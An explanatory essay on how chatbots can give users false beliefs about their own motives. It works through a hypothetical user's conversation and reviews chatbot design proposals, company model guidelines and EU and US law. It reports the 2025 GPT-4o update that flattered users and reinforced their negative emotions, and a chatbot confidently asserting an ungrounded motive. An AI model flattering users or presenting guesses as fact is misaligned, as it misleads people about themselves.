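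The researchers tested two safeguards: looking for errors in the report and watching police body-camera footage. They describe these as "largely effective" in the journal abstract, but as offering "partial protection" in their conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026). Either way, some of the influence probably remained.

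Both safeguards let people check the report against either the accurate summary they had read the day before or the footage. A chatbot user can similarly scroll back to her own words, but she has no such record of her motive. Checking can therefore protect Dana from a saved note that misquotes her, but not from a mistaken explanation of something she did say.

A record can also distort what people report. Anderson et al. (2025) discuss the worry that police officers who watch their footage before writing a report may change their account to fit it. They cite a study in which people who reviewed body-camera footage changed their reports to include only what the camera had shown. If Dana reread her chat before trying to remember the day of the refusal, she might recall only what she had typed. It would be safer for her to write down what she remembers before rereading the chat.

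Late corrections don't work for everyone. In *Lie for Me*, an interviewer bluntly asked 54 children to say that a chemist had broken a test tube during a magic show, and 34 of them did. A week later, the children learned that this interviewer had made mistakes and had led children to make them too. Most took the accusation back, but about a third of the 34 repeated it. Some of them may never have believed it, so this isn't a measure of false belief. Still, preventing a false suggestion is better than relying on a later correction.

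### Designs for conversations about oneself

The safeguards so far come from police work and research on misinformation. Several other designs would suit conversations about motives better, but nobody seems to have tested whether any of them prevents false self-knowledge.

A chatbot could offer several rival explanations instead of one, to address the problem in Batista and Griffiths's model, where a user becomes surer of a theory because she sees only evidence that fits it. With two theories, Dana can ask whether a memory supports one more than the other. Her memory of letting a colleague present her work, for example, fits a fear of outdoing her father and a dislike of public speaking equally well.

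Offering rival explanations has its own risks. Users may assume the list includes the true cause when it doesn't. They may also pick the explanation that is most flattering or easiest to put into words. Each explanation is also a suggestion, so the chatbot should ask what the user remembers before it lists any.

A conversational AI could also mark its guesses as guesses. The warning experiments suggest that a standard phrase at the end of every reply would have little effect, so the AI should mark each guess individually and give its grounds. Nobody can check a percentage without knowing what people in the user's situation really feel, even if it seems more precise than "perhaps". In Monteiro and colleagues' illustration of their tool for inspecting inferences, for example, the tool infers with 78% confidence that a woman may feel pressure to work while ill, after she asks for help with a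 sick-leave note and mentions that she can still send some work that night. Displaying a percentage might also do harm, since people's confidence in their own judgments drifted towards the AI's displayed confidence in Li and colleagues' income experiment.

Showing users their original words would help prevent misquotation and forgetting where an idea came from. Monteiro and colleagues' tool links every inference to the facts it rests on, and those facts to the messages that contained them. When users talk about themselves, saved notes should also record who first raised each idea. For example, writing "The chatbot suggested that Dana feared outdoing her father, and she didn't answer" instead of "Dana fears outdoing her father" would prevent the chatbot from later presenting its own guess as something she said.

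Users could then correct or delete what a service has stored. Some of Monteiro and colleagues' participants wanted this. The tool had treated one participant's single request as a habit, and she wished she could reply, "chat, you're wrong." Several chatbot services already let people read and delete saved memories. But a chatbot can draw new inferences from old chats at any time, and these won't appear in a list of saved facts. Users can also correct only the errors they recognise. If Dana already believes the theory about her father, she will agree with the note and leave it there.

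The last design is to check a claim against the person's behaviour or with people who know her. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) gives one reason to do so. A language model interviewed people for about an hour, asking open questions about their lives. The paper concludes that such interviews bring out people's traits but not the policies they use to make decisions. A chatbot that has heard a lot about Dana may therefore describe her character well and still misjudge how she decides.

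For a decision people make repeatedly, an app could compare their explanation with their past choices. For a single decision, other people may be more useful. Dana's partner might remember that, on the evening she read the offer, she complained about the travel. That memory would be better evidence than his opinion of her psychology, which may rest on the same general ideas about fathers and daughters that everyone else holds. But asking him would reduce her privacy, so she should decide whether to do it.

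### Dana's conversation rewritten

Suppose Dana tells the chatbot the same things as before. A more careful first reply might be:

> I can't tell from this why you turned it down. What do you remember about the day you decided? You can start wherever you like, and it's fine if you don't remember much.

This is an open invitation, and it makes "I don't know" an acceptable answer. Suppose she replies that she read the offer on the train, that her stomach sank at the part about weekly meetings, and that she refused the next morning. The chatbot could then continue:

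> You wrote that your stomach sank when you read about the meetings. What happened between then and the next morning?

It has repeated her words without turning a sinking stomach into fear. If she remembers nothing more and asks what it thinks, it could say:

> I can only guess. You may not have wanted to run those meetings. The train journey may have put you off, though you haven't said so. You also mentioned your father's job, but I don't know whether you thought about it that day. I may have missed the real reason. Did you tell anyone what you were thinking before you refused?

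The chatbot still offers the theory about her father, but in a weaker form. It could leave the theory out, but she brought him up herself and may want to talk about him. It also gives its reasons for each guess and asks for evidence from before the conversation. If it saves anything, it should save her account of the train, not its guesses.

This version might still mislead her. She could blame the meetings because the chatbot repeated that detail, although her stomach may have sunk for another reason. Researchers could compare the rewritten replies with the original one using the experiment on repeated choices described earlier, where they would know what had driven people's decisions.

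### What caution costs

A chatbot that never interpreted anything would avoid suggesting false motives, but it might be much less useful. Dana asked for an explanation, and she may have found the right one only because somebody proposed it. A participant in Monteiro and colleagues' study said, perhaps correctly, that seeing the inferences made her look back on what she usually worried about and learn more about herself.

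People also come to these conversations with false beliefs. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she is too sensitive, and describes a partner who controls her money and reads her messages. If the chatbot only asks what happened next, it leaves her explanation unchallenged. Telling her that many people would find this behaviour controlling would help her more. That is an interpretation, but it concerns conduct she has described rather than a hidden motive, so both she and the chatbot can check it against her account.

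Some users will find the questions tiresome. In BIT's experiment, far fewer people finished the survey with the reflective chatbot than without AI, and the chatbot was worse than direct advice at correcting one common error. If a careful chatbot annoys people, they can switch to one that tells them what they want to hear. Companies that compete for users have a reason to avoid losing them this way, so their published policies are worth examining.

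### What companies promise

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company wrote that the model had not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and reinforced their negative emotions. OpenAI hadn't intended this and withdrew the update within days. A chatbot that agrees with a person's doubts about her own character can mislead her about herself.

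OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI promised not to allow its models to be used to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that models should be truthful and objective by default unless a user explicitly instructs otherwise, and that avoiding sycophancy is also a default. So a model shouldn't agree with Dana just because she seems to want it to.

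The company has since revised the document. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section on being clear about their limits. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists an October update that clarified guidance on memory and personalization. Both updates are directly relevant to cases where a saved note repeats a guess about someone's motives.

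Anthropic publishes a similar document for Claude, called a constitution. In the version released in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude not to flatter users or encourage dependence for its own sake. It also asks Claude to express no more confidence than the evidence warrants, and to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, without exploiting psychological weaknesses.

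The rules on truthfulness and confidence cover what happened to Dana, because her chatbot made a confident claim without good grounds, which breaks those rules whatever the reason. Rules against manipulation probably don't cover it, because the chatbot offered its theory openly and wasn't trying to steer her towards anything.

But these documents describe what companies are aiming for. OpenAI says that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, and that the Spec covers only the model, not product features such as memory. It also notes that a model rarely knows a user's full situation. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests for how well models follow the document, and OpenAI reports that newer models do better. These tests grade the model's replies, so they can't detect when a reply that looks reasonable leaves someone with a false belief a week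 later.

### What the law covers

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

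The ban covers techniques that have this effect, whether or not the company intends the harm. But an honest mistaken guess is hardly a manipulative or deceptive technique, and a false belief isn't enough by itself. Dana would have to act on it, perhaps by refusing another job, and a court would have to regard the loss as significant. The same article also bans systems that exploit people's vulnerability because of age, disability or their social or economic situation. That ban has the same harm threshold, and the vulnerabilities it lists don't include ordinary uncertainty about one's motives.

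European data protection law comes closer to covering this problem because it doesn't depend on manipulation or intent. The General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to take reasonable steps to keep personal data accurate, and it lets people ask to see, correct or erase data about themselves. Opinions and assessments can count as personal data, so a saved note that Dana refused a promotion out of fear would probably qualify, even if the chatbot invented the fear.

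It would be difficult for her to prove the note wrong, because there is no record of her motive. She would have a stronger case that the note presents a guess as fact, or that she never said what it attributes to her. But she would have to suspect the note was wrong before she could complain about it, and erasing it wouldn't change what she now believes.

Several US states have passed laws on AI and mental health. Illinois adopted the strictest of the early ones in August 2025. It forbids companies from offering or advertising AI therapy unless a licensed professional conducts the therapy, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work, but may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients or make therapeutic decisions on its own. Nevada prohibits companies from claiming that their AI can provide mental health care, and Utah requires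 mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires similar disclosure when a user might mistake the chatbot for a person, and requires procedures for responding to suicidal users.

Some of these laws may not survive. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, so each one stays in force unless a court blocks it or Congress overrides it.

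Dana's conversation would probably be legal even in Illinois, because she asked a general-purpose chatbot about a career decision and nobody had offered her therapy. The Illinois law would apply if a company sold the same chatbot as an AI therapist, whether or not its explanation was true. A licensed human therapist could give her the same false explanation without breaking that law.
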